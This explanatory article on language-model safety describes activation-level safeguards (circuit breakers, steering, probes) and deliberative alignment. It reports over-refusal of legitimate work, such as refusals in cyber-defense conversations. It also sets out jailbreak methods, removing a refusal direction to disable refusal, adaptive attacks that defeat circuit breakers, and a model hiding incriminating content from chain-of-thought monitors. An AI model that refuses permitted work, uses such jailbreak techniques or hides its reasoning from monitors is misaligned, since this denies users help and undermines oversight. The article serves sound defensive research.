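# Combining activation-level controls with visible reasoning in language model safety

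## What is being combined, and where does each safeguard act?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text a small piece at a time. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making drugs or weapons. People often get past this training with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks, so developers add other safeguards. One kind acts on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Another has the model write out its reasoning about whether a request is safe before answering.

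Some deployed systems already use both kinds of safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections around GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. They include trained refusals, classifiers that read the model's internal numbers, and automated monitoring of its written reasoning. Engineers call a model's full set of safeguards its safety stack. Having several is meant to provide defense in depth, meaning that one safeguard may catch what another misses. In OpenAI's stack, the two kinds mostly address different dangers. The company added the internal classifiers to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, and it uses the reasoning monitor to catch unauthorized actions by the model itself. Their presence in one product therefore doesn't show whether they help each other against the same harmful request.

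### From prompt to answer

Following a single request through a model shows where safeguards can act. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) asked gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that anyone can download, which equipment a fentanyl laboratory needs and how to buy it in Mexico without leaving a trail. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dimensions.

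Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 201,088. The model turns each token into a vector of 2,880 numbers and passes it through 24 layers, each of which adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the vector for the token at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$ as $x_i^{(l)}$, and the work of one layer as

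$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The first step, attention, brings in information from the token and all the tokens before it. The second step, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. In gpt-oss-20b, the MLP has 32 variants, and the model uses four for each token. The vectors are the model's activations. Each layer adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Counting only the vector at the start of each layer, gpt-oss-20b computes 24 × 2,880 = 69,120 numbers for every token it reads or writes.

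After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each of the 201,088 possible next tokens. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

An ordinary chat model's first token is already part of the answer, so, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, the model has to refuse or comply at the boundary between prompt and response. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it could make that decision before the reasoning starts, during it, or at the switch to the answer. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning in an "analysis" channel and their answer in a separate "final" channel. On the fentanyl request, the model wrote in the analysis channel that the request was disallowed content, named a policy category ("Illicit behavior") and concluded that it must refuse. It then wrote a one-line apology in the final channel.

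Researchers call this reasoning visible because it is text that can be read, whether or not the user sees it. OpenAI advises developers not to show gpt-oss reasoning to users without filtering or summarizing it, since it can contain made-up content and language that does not meet the company's safety standards.

The two families of safeguard meet where the model reads its own reasoning back. Within the network, information moves only upward through the layers and forward through the tokens, so something computed in layer 20 cannot reach layer 5 at a later token internally. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can get there only through the written text, because each token the model writes enters again at the bottom layer. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to use the text as working memory. A model can do short ones entirely in its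 activations, so harmless-looking reasoning text is weak evidence that nothing harmful is going on. How much developers can learn from the text also varies between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

Because of this loop, a safeguard that alters activations can also alter the reasoning the model writes, which in turn changes the activations at every later token. Activation controls and visible reasoning both give access to the same process, so we have no reason to assume in advance that they fail independently.

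### Training or run time, reading or changing

Safeguards differ in two ways that people often conflate when they sort them by whether they are "internal". They differ in timing, because developers can either train a safeguard into the model's weights (its stored parameters) or run it alongside the model while it generates. They also differ in effect, because some change what the model computes or writes, while others only read it.

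| Safeguard | What developers do beforehand | What happens at run time | Where it acts | Reads or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Train the model's weights | Nothing beyond the model's normal computation | Activations on harmful content | Changes |
| Steering | Compute a direction from example requests | Software adds or removes the direction | Activations at chosen layers | Changes |
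| Probe | Train a small separate classifier | The classifier scores the activations | Activations, often at one layer | Reads |
| Deliberative alignment | Train the model's weights | The model reasons in text about its safety policy | Reasoning text, before the answer | Changes |
| Reasoning monitor | Set up a second model or classifier | The monitor checks the text | Reasoning text | Reads |

Circuit breakers work entirely through training, although the name suggests a switch that trips while the model is running. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model to move its activations on harmful content away from those that would produce it. The trained model takes no extra computation to run and needs no separate detector.

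Steering is usually applied at run time, but it can also be built into the weights. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from every activation while the model generated text. They then got the identical effect by editing the weights once so that no part of the network could write along that direction. They did this to disable refusal, which makes it an attack, but the two methods are equivalent whatever the purpose.

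A probe produces a score but does not itself stop a response. Someone has to decide whether a high score should block the answer, trigger a slower check, or turn on steering. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) combines a probe with steering. The probe reads the activations and scores the prompt once, and if the score passes a threshold, software pushes the activations toward refusal for the whole response.

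Developers train deliberative alignment into a model, as they do circuit breakers, and OpenAI used it on the gpt-oss models. The training teaches the model to recall safety rules and reason about them, but the safeguard works only through the reasoning the model writes at run time. Presumably anything that shortens or diverts that reasoning also weakens the safeguard, even if the weights don't change.

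Research on these methods has developed separately. *Self-Guard* (2026), a paper on defending reasoning models, reviews safety training for such models under one heading and activation steering under another. This separation is one reason few studies test the two together.

### Two error rates

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

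Suppose a tester sends a model five harmful requests and five harmless ones, and makes the test harder by putting alarming words in the harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains pairs of this kind, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) and one about killing a person. If the model answers one harmful request and refuses two harmless ones, its attack success rate is 1/5, or 20%, and its over-refusal rate is 2/5, or 40%. A program that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. *XSTest* describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". A program that answers everything has the opposite scores. An attack success rate on its own is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of a safeguard.

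Real models have shown a similar trade-off between answering harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Developers have weakened this link in newer models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and over-refusal among the lowest of its recent models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects. But over-refusal persists in specialized work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition and found that models refused 12.2% of them. The most safety-focused model refused 19.5% and an open-source one 6.6%. Models refused prompts with words like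 "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent prompts without them.

Both rates also depend on testing choices that the headline number doesn't show. Attack success depends mainly on which attack is used. In a comparison by Arditi and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 complied with 0% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with 34.5% when an automated method called GCG had optimized a jailbreak for each request. Over-refusal depends on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), fully refused 38% of their safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts both kinds, which would put that model near 60%. Figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable,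 and a claim about a combination of safeguards needs all its numbers from the same test.

### What a combination can do

Adding a second safeguard can increase protection, leave it unchanged while adding overhead, or reduce it. To illustrate these outcomes with the ten-request example, suppose the harmful requests are numbered 1 to 5. The model answers requests 1 and 2 with steering alone, and requests 2 and 3 with safety reasoning alone, so the attack success rate is 40% under each safeguard. The tester then switches on both.

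If only request 2 still gets a harmful answer, the rate has fallen to 20% and combining the safeguards has added protection, provided that the model refuses no more harmless requests than before. If the safeguards duplicated each other, reasoning alone would have failed on requests 1 and 2, as steering does, and the rate with both would stay at 40%. If requests 1, 2 and 4 all get harmful answers, the rate rises to 60%, and one safeguard must have interfered with the other, because each stopped request 4 on its own.

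Safeguards can interfere with each other in this way inside a single model, where each one changes the material the other works on. Two separate filters that can each block a request cannot interfere this way, because the request has to pass both.

A proper test thus needs four conditions (neither safeguard, each one alone, and both together) with the same requests and attacks, and a record of which requests succeeded as well as how many. Two safeguards together may simply refuse more of everything, so the test should compare the pair with the better single safeguard, made strict enough to refuse as many harmless requests as the pair does. Results for a whole safety stack cannot replace this comparison. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls the safety stack "more than the sum of its parts" and reports that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially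 harmful activity than those of earlier models. Readers cannot tell from that total which layers contributed, or whether any two of them overlap.

Each result has a published example, though none of the examples pairs an activation control with safety reasoning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is an example of added protection, since it found that combining activation probes with external classifiers improved performance. Both components detect harm without altering the model, so they had little opportunity to interfere with each other.

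Bosco and Srinivasan's steering system is a clear case of duplication. On Falcon-Mamba, a model that does not use attention, it cut the success rate of one family of jailbreaks from 98.0% to 5.0%. A much simpler rule, which returned a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired, did just as well, so the probe had supplied all the protection. Few papers include this control, and without it a reader would have credited the steering.

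*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that writing a chain of thought significantly suppresses the safety behavior that a reasoning model otherwise has. The paper's remedy, training a safety signal into the activations that precede the reasoning, lowered attack success without harming reasoning ability. The suppression finding concerns reasoning in general, and reasoning about a written safety policy may well have a different effect.

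## How do circuit breakers, steering and probes work?

When a model reads or writes harmful text, its activations tend to point in different directions than they do on ordinary text. Circuit breakers, steering and probes all depend on this difference, which fairly simple geometry can detect.

### Circuit breakers

Representation rerouting, the main training method of Zou and colleagues, needs two collections of text. The "circuit breaker set" holds harmful requests and answers, which an uncensored language model wrote. The "retain set" holds text on which the model should keep working as before. It includes UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless.

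A model that already refuses well goes into a refusing state when it gets a harmful request, so its activations are not the ones that produce harmful answers. Zou and colleagues avoided this by deleting the requests from the training data and keeping only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added examples of refusals to the retain set so that the training would not damage the model's existing refusals.

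Training then compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other has LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that training can change while the original weights stay fixed. Both copies process the same texts, and the training program compares their activations at chosen layers (layers 10 and 20 in this case). Write $h$ for an activation in the frozen copy and $h'$ for the matching one in the trained copy. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

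$$L_s = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h_s\cdot h'_s}{\lVert h_s\rVert\,\lVert h'_s\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Training lowers the loss by turning the harmful activation away from its original direction, and it gains nothing by going past a right angle. On ordinary text, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

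$$L_r = \lVert h_r - h'_r\rVert.$$

The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change over the $T$ steps of training:

$$L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r,\qquad c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$, so the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 while the retaining weight rises from 0 to 5. Early steps disrupt the harmful directions, and later steps increasingly repair the side effects.

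Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. At step 75, halfway through training, the frozen copy computes (3, 4) on a harmful token and the trained copy computes (4, 3). The cosine between these activations is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so they still point almost the same way. On an ordinary token the frozen copy computes (2, 1) and the trained copy (2, 2), a distance of 1. The loss at this step multiplies the cosine by 7.5 and the distance by 2.5, which gives 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 1 = 9.7. If further training moves the trained copy's harmful activation to (−4, 3) and its ordinary one to (2, 1.1), the cosine falls to 0 and the distance to 0.1. With the same multipliers, the loss would then be 0.25.

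The later layers learned to continue harmful text from something like (3, 4), and they now receive (−4, 3). Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. The result can be a refusal or gibberish, so Zou and colleagues counted refusals in these models partly by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. The break can also happen before the model writes anything. When they supplied the opening words of a harmful recipe as the start of Llama 3's answer, the activations of the two copies diverged from layer 10 onward while the model was still processing those words.

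In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful behaviors, with no attack and with nine kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B, another small open model. On Llama 3, the success rate of starting the answer for the model fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. The clearest drawback was over-refusal. On 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

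Circuit breakers did much worse in later adaptive evaluations. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate against the same models, using access that users of a hosted model don't have. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, trained circuit breakers on four other small models and used an attack that optimizes against the defended model. It succeeded 49% to 68% of the time, compared with 62% to 74% on the undefended models. They trained on only 320 harmful behaviors, which may explain part of the weakness. Protection against ordinary jailbreaks also varies by model. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that circuit breakers cut attack success by almost three quarters on Llama 3.1 8B but by only a fifth on Qwen 2.5 7B.

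### The refusal direction

Steering needs a direction to push in. Arditi and colleagues found one for refusal by running a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction in the chat format, just before the answer begins, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x.$$

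The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so $r$ points roughly from answering toward refusing. Each pairing of a layer with one of those token positions gives its own candidate for $r$. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best caused refusal when added and prevented it when removed, while changing little else.

To add the direction, software replaces each activation $x$ at the chosen layer with

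$$x' = x + \alpha r,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. Arditi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. To remove it, software subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it, at every layer and every token:

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r,\qquad \hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert.$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the average activation is (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmless request with activation (2, 0) has a component of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 along the refusal direction. Adding $r$ at full strength changes the activation to (5, 4) and raises the component to 6.2. Adding it at half strength gives (3.5, 2), with a component of 3.7. Removing the direction from the original activation gives (1.28, −0.96), with a component of 0.

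The experiments covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga and warned that the poses could strain the body. These results are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but nobody would deploy the plain version as a safeguard, because adding a constant raises refusal on all requests.

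Steering strength is also hard to set. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, note that a large coefficient can make the output incoherent and a small one may have no effect. They searched by hand for a suitable strength and set of layers.

Researchers have since qualified the idea that a single direction accounts for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of refusals, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) steered with several directions at once and concluded that the geometry of refusal depends on the context. A direction that works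 on one set of requests may therefore control refusal less reliably on another.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Lee and colleagues dealt with the over-refusal problem by adding a condition. Their method, CAST (conditional activation steering), uses one vector $v$ to produce refusal and another vector $c$ to decide whether to apply it:

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v,\qquad s=\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert},\qquad f(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

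The score $s$ measures how closely the activation lines up with $c$. If $c$ = (1, 0) and $h$ = (3, 4), the score is 3/5 = 0.6, and a threshold $\theta$ of 0.5 would switch steering on. It then stays on for the rest of the response. (Their software also applies a squashing function when it computes the score, which changes the values but not the logic.)

The refusal vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each combined with 100 typical openings, some refusing and some complying. Principal component analysis extracted the main direction of difference between the refusing and complying examples. The condition vector came from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts across 45 categories, each paired with a harmless one. An automatic search picked the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counted as harmful. On the model Hermes 2 Pro, steering switched on when the score at layer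 7 was below 0.048, so harmful prompts at that layer aligned less with the condition vector than harmless ones did. The vector is useful because it separates the two groups, but it may not represent "harm" in any deeper sense.

CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 new harmful prompts, and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 harmless ones. In the published comparison, Qwen 1.5's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. Because CAST changes no weights, the same code can run on Qwen 1.5 models with 1.8 billion or 32 billion parameters.

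These models had weak refusal training to begin with, and the prompts were plain harmful requests. The method did much worse when Chua and colleagues tried it against four jailbreak methods on better-trained models. They put circuit breakers and their own method, HARC, through the same test:

| Model and safeguard | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate (XSTest) | Math score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
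| Llama 3.1 8B, no addition | 43.0% | 10.9% | 74.4% |
| with circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 74.8% |
| with CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 58.0% |
| with HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no addition | 63.2% | 9.1% | 80.8% |
| with circuit breakers | 50.9% | 5.7% | 80.4% |
| with CAST | 58.9% | 12.6% | 76.4% |
| with HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

On Llama, CAST stopped few of the jailbreaks, more than doubled over-refusal and lowered the math score by 16 points. A detector that fires on grade-school math problems would explain the lower math score. The low over-refusal of circuit breakers should be interpreted with some caution, because the original recipe includes XSTest in the training data.

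*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several newer methods that refine the condition for steering, including AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength to each request, and AlphaSteer, which learns a steering rule under a mathematical constraint meant to preserve behavior on harmless requests.

### Limits on how activations may move

A fixed push moves an activation by the same amount whether it is already in a safe region or far from one. Several methods from 2026 instead define a permitted region and correct only the activations outside it.

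Activation capping is the simplest of them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computes a direction $v$ that runs from other characters a model can play toward its default assistant character, and sets a floor $\tau$ on how far activations may fall along it:

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0).$$

If $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\tau$ = 3, the activation (2, 0) has a component of 1.2 along $v$, which is 1.8 below $\tau$. Software adds 1.8$v$ to get (3.08, 1.44), whose component is exactly 3. It would leave the activation (5, 4) unchanged because its component is 6.2, which is already above $\tau$.

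The floor was the 25th percentile of values seen across a large set of conversations, and capping worked only when applied to several neighboring layers at once. On jailbreaks that ask the model to play a compliant character, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The same tests were used to choose the best settings, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. These jailbreaks worked at least 65% of the time on the undefended models, so a quarter or more would still succeed. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. Where a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, capping would alter ordinary answers.

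Tran and colleagues replaced the straight floor with a learned, curved boundary. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains a small neural network $b$ on activations from safe and unsafe responses so that $b(h) \ge 0$ on safe ones and $b(h) < 0$ on unsafe ones. It then borrows a tool from control engineering, the control barrier function, which keeps a moving system such as a robot inside a safe region. The moving system here is the activation at one layer, which changes from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$ as the model goes from one token to the next. BarrierSteer looks for the movement $u$ closest to the model's own that satisfies

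$$\nabla b(h_t)\cdot u+\alpha\, b(h_t)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where the gradient $\nabla b$ points in the direction in which $b$ grows fastest. The corrected activation is $h_{t-1}+u$.

For example, suppose everything to the right of 1 on the horizontal axis is unsafe, so that $b(h) = 1 - h_1$ and the gradient is (−1, 0). The model's activation moves from (0.8, 0) to (1.4, 0.5), which overshoots the boundary by 0.4. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, the smallest correction that satisfies the condition yields (0.796, 0.5). This correction cancels the movement toward the unsafe side, pushes the activation back a further 0.004 and leaves the vertical movement unchanged. With $\alpha$ = 1, the result is (0.4, 0.5), because the further push is 0.4, equal to the overshoot. The strength $\alpha$ therefore controls how far the method pulls back activations that have crossed the boundary.

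Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer at $\alpha$ = 0.01 on four models. The figure before the arrow in each cell is for the undefended model.

| Model | Attack success, nine fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attack | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Math score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
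| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The adaptive column is more reliable than the results for the nine fixed attacks, because the boundary was trained on those same attacks, although with different harmful requests. Near-zero rates on the fixed attacks therefore show mainly that the method recognizes attacks it has seen. Against the adaptive attack, protection ranged from nearly complete on Llama 2 to slight on Gemma 2, where results also varied widely between training runs.

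On Qwen2 the math score fell by almost half. Three other steering methods caused nearly the same drop, and lowering the strength tenfold did not restore the score, so the size of the correction can't be the main cause. When the strength was raised to $\alpha$ = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time on Qwen2, but the model refused 76.9% of XSTest's safe prompts, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped from 55.7% to 37.8%.

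HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) builds its limits into the model's weights. Earlier work had found that models represent "this request is harmful" and "I should refuse" along separate directions. Chua and colleagues measured both during successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that assign the model an unrestricted persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal high. Prompts reworded by an attacking model suppressed the harmfulness signal but not refusal. Requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both. This plausibly explains CAST's weakness, since a detector that reads harmfulness from the prompt has little to detect when the jailbreak has suppressed that signal.

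While the model was writing its harmful answer, however, the harmfulness signal came back, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the programming ones. HARC therefore trains the two signals to rise together, both at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the response. With $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the cosines between the activations and the two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

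$$L_h=\max(0,\ m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\ m-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

On harmful prompts, the harmfulness and refusal signals must both reach the margin $m$ before the loss falls to zero. If the margin were 0.4 and a jailbreak produced a harmfulness signal of 0.5 and a refusal signal of −0.1, the loss would be 0 for harmfulness plus 0.5 for refusal, and training would raise only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss penalizes either signal when it is positive. Further terms train the model to write explicit refusals and keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones.

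HARC had the best balance of results in the comparison above, and it refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest than the original models. It did little against requests disguised as code, which still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. Those prompts barely activate either direction, so the training has almost nothing to amplify. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed against HARC, which is a serious gap given the history of circuit breakers. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC's training by further training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

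### Probes and their thresholds

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned vector $w$ and averages the results over the $n$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j+b\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $b$ is a learned constant. To train the probe, developers run the model on texts labeled harmful or harmless, save the activations from one layer, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as well as possible. Since the language model computes the activations anyway, running the probe takes almost no extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model would need to read the same text.

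A threshold turns a probe's score into a decision. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

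The lopsided weights make sense because attacks are rare. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Refusing every flagged request would then annoy many more innocent users than attackers, so the threshold has to suit whatever happens after an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used stricter thresholds in its comparisons, refusing 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

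Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score +5 each, and all the others score −1. The average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the plain linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Their selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest window score, which would be +5 in the example. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, however, because a longer text has more chances to produce a stray high score. One design that took the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

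Google has deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues. However, their selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breakers trained on the same data, and matched their over-refusal rates closely. The probe checked every token of the response and replaced the whole response with a refusal if any token scored too high. On Llama 3 8B, the probes and the circuit breakers each led to refusals of 6.2% of WildChat requests, up from 2.2% for the original model. The average attack success rate was 32.6% for the original model, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral 7B, it was 14.3% with the neural probe and 11.2%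 with circuit breakers. Reading the activations therefore gave much of the protection that changing them did, without producing garbled text. The attacks did not target the probe, so the attack success rate would probably be higher if the attacker knew about it.

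## How does a model use reasoning to decide what is safe?

Circuit breakers, steering and probes all learn what counts as harmful from example texts, and none contains a rule that a person could read. Deliberative alignment instead starts from written rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced the method for the company's o-series reasoning models, attributes many jailbreaks and needless refusals to two weaknesses of earlier safety training. Models had to respond at once, without time to work through difficult requests. They also never saw the written policies, which developers used only to decide which example answers to reward, so they had to infer the rules from the examples.

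### Training on a written policy

Suppose a user asks, "How can I see where my 16-year-old daughter's phone is without her noticing?" An imaginary policy on surveillance has three rules:

1. Do not explain how to track another adult secretly.
2. Parents may get help with supervising a child under 18.
3. If permission depends on a claim that nobody can check, give only help that would be acceptable if the claim were false.

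Developers start with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has had no safety training. They put the policy and the request into its prompt, and the model makes several attempts, each with reasoning and an answer. In one, it might refuse outright. In another, it might cite rule 2 and explain how to hide a tracking app. In a third, it might cite rule 3, since a hidden app works just as well on an adult partner and nobody can confirm that the user is a parent. It would then suggest the phone's ordinary family location sharing, which the daughter can see, and decline to explain how to hide an app. Another model, the judge, has access to the policy and scores the attempts. It should prefer the third, and the developers keep the best examples for training.

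They then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. Write $p$ for the request, $\pi$ for the policy, $c$ for the reasoning and $r$ for the answer. The model $G$ generates the examples with the policy in view and learns from them without it:

$$(c,r)\sim G(\,\cdot\mid \pi,p),\qquad\text{then maximize}\quad \log G(c,r\mid p).$$

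The reasoning refers to the rules, so the model must learn the rules to predict the reasoning well. Developers could instead include the policy in every prompt, but this would slow the model down, and the model might overlook the relevant rule (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*).

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, the judge scores the answers against the policy, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. According to BlueDot, an organization that teaches courses on AI safety, the judge is given the model's reasoning when it selects training examples, but only the request and the final answer during reinforcement learning. If the judge lowered the score because the model's reasoning included "The user may be lying, but I'll explain it anyway," the model might learn to leave that sentence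 out and still give the answer. Keeping the reasoning from the judge removes this incentive, which makes the reasoning more useful for later monitoring. However, reinforcement learning then doesn't correct bad reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer.

At run time, the trained model recalls the rules from memory. In an example OpenAI published, a user wrote to its o1 model in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told it to respond without printing the decoded message. The hidden question was how to take payments for a porn site so that the police could not trace them. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the question, noted that the user was trying to trick it, recalled the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refused.

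### Test results since 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on XSTest and on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that testers combine with known jailbreaks. Of these models, o1 had the best combination of jailbreak resistance and low over-refusal. However, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people designed those jailbreaks against models that don't reason about a policy.

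The gpt-oss models of 2025 also did well against known jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in 97.9% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the type of harm. It did worse on a set of deliberately difficult conversations modeled on real use, where only 69.2% of its responses were safe in conversations about nonviolent illegal activity.

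GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap probably overstates the improvement because, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, attacking models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier models. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra also improved against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns. OpenAI credits new robustness training for these gains. Both models reason before answering, so the comparison can't show how much protection the reasoning provides.

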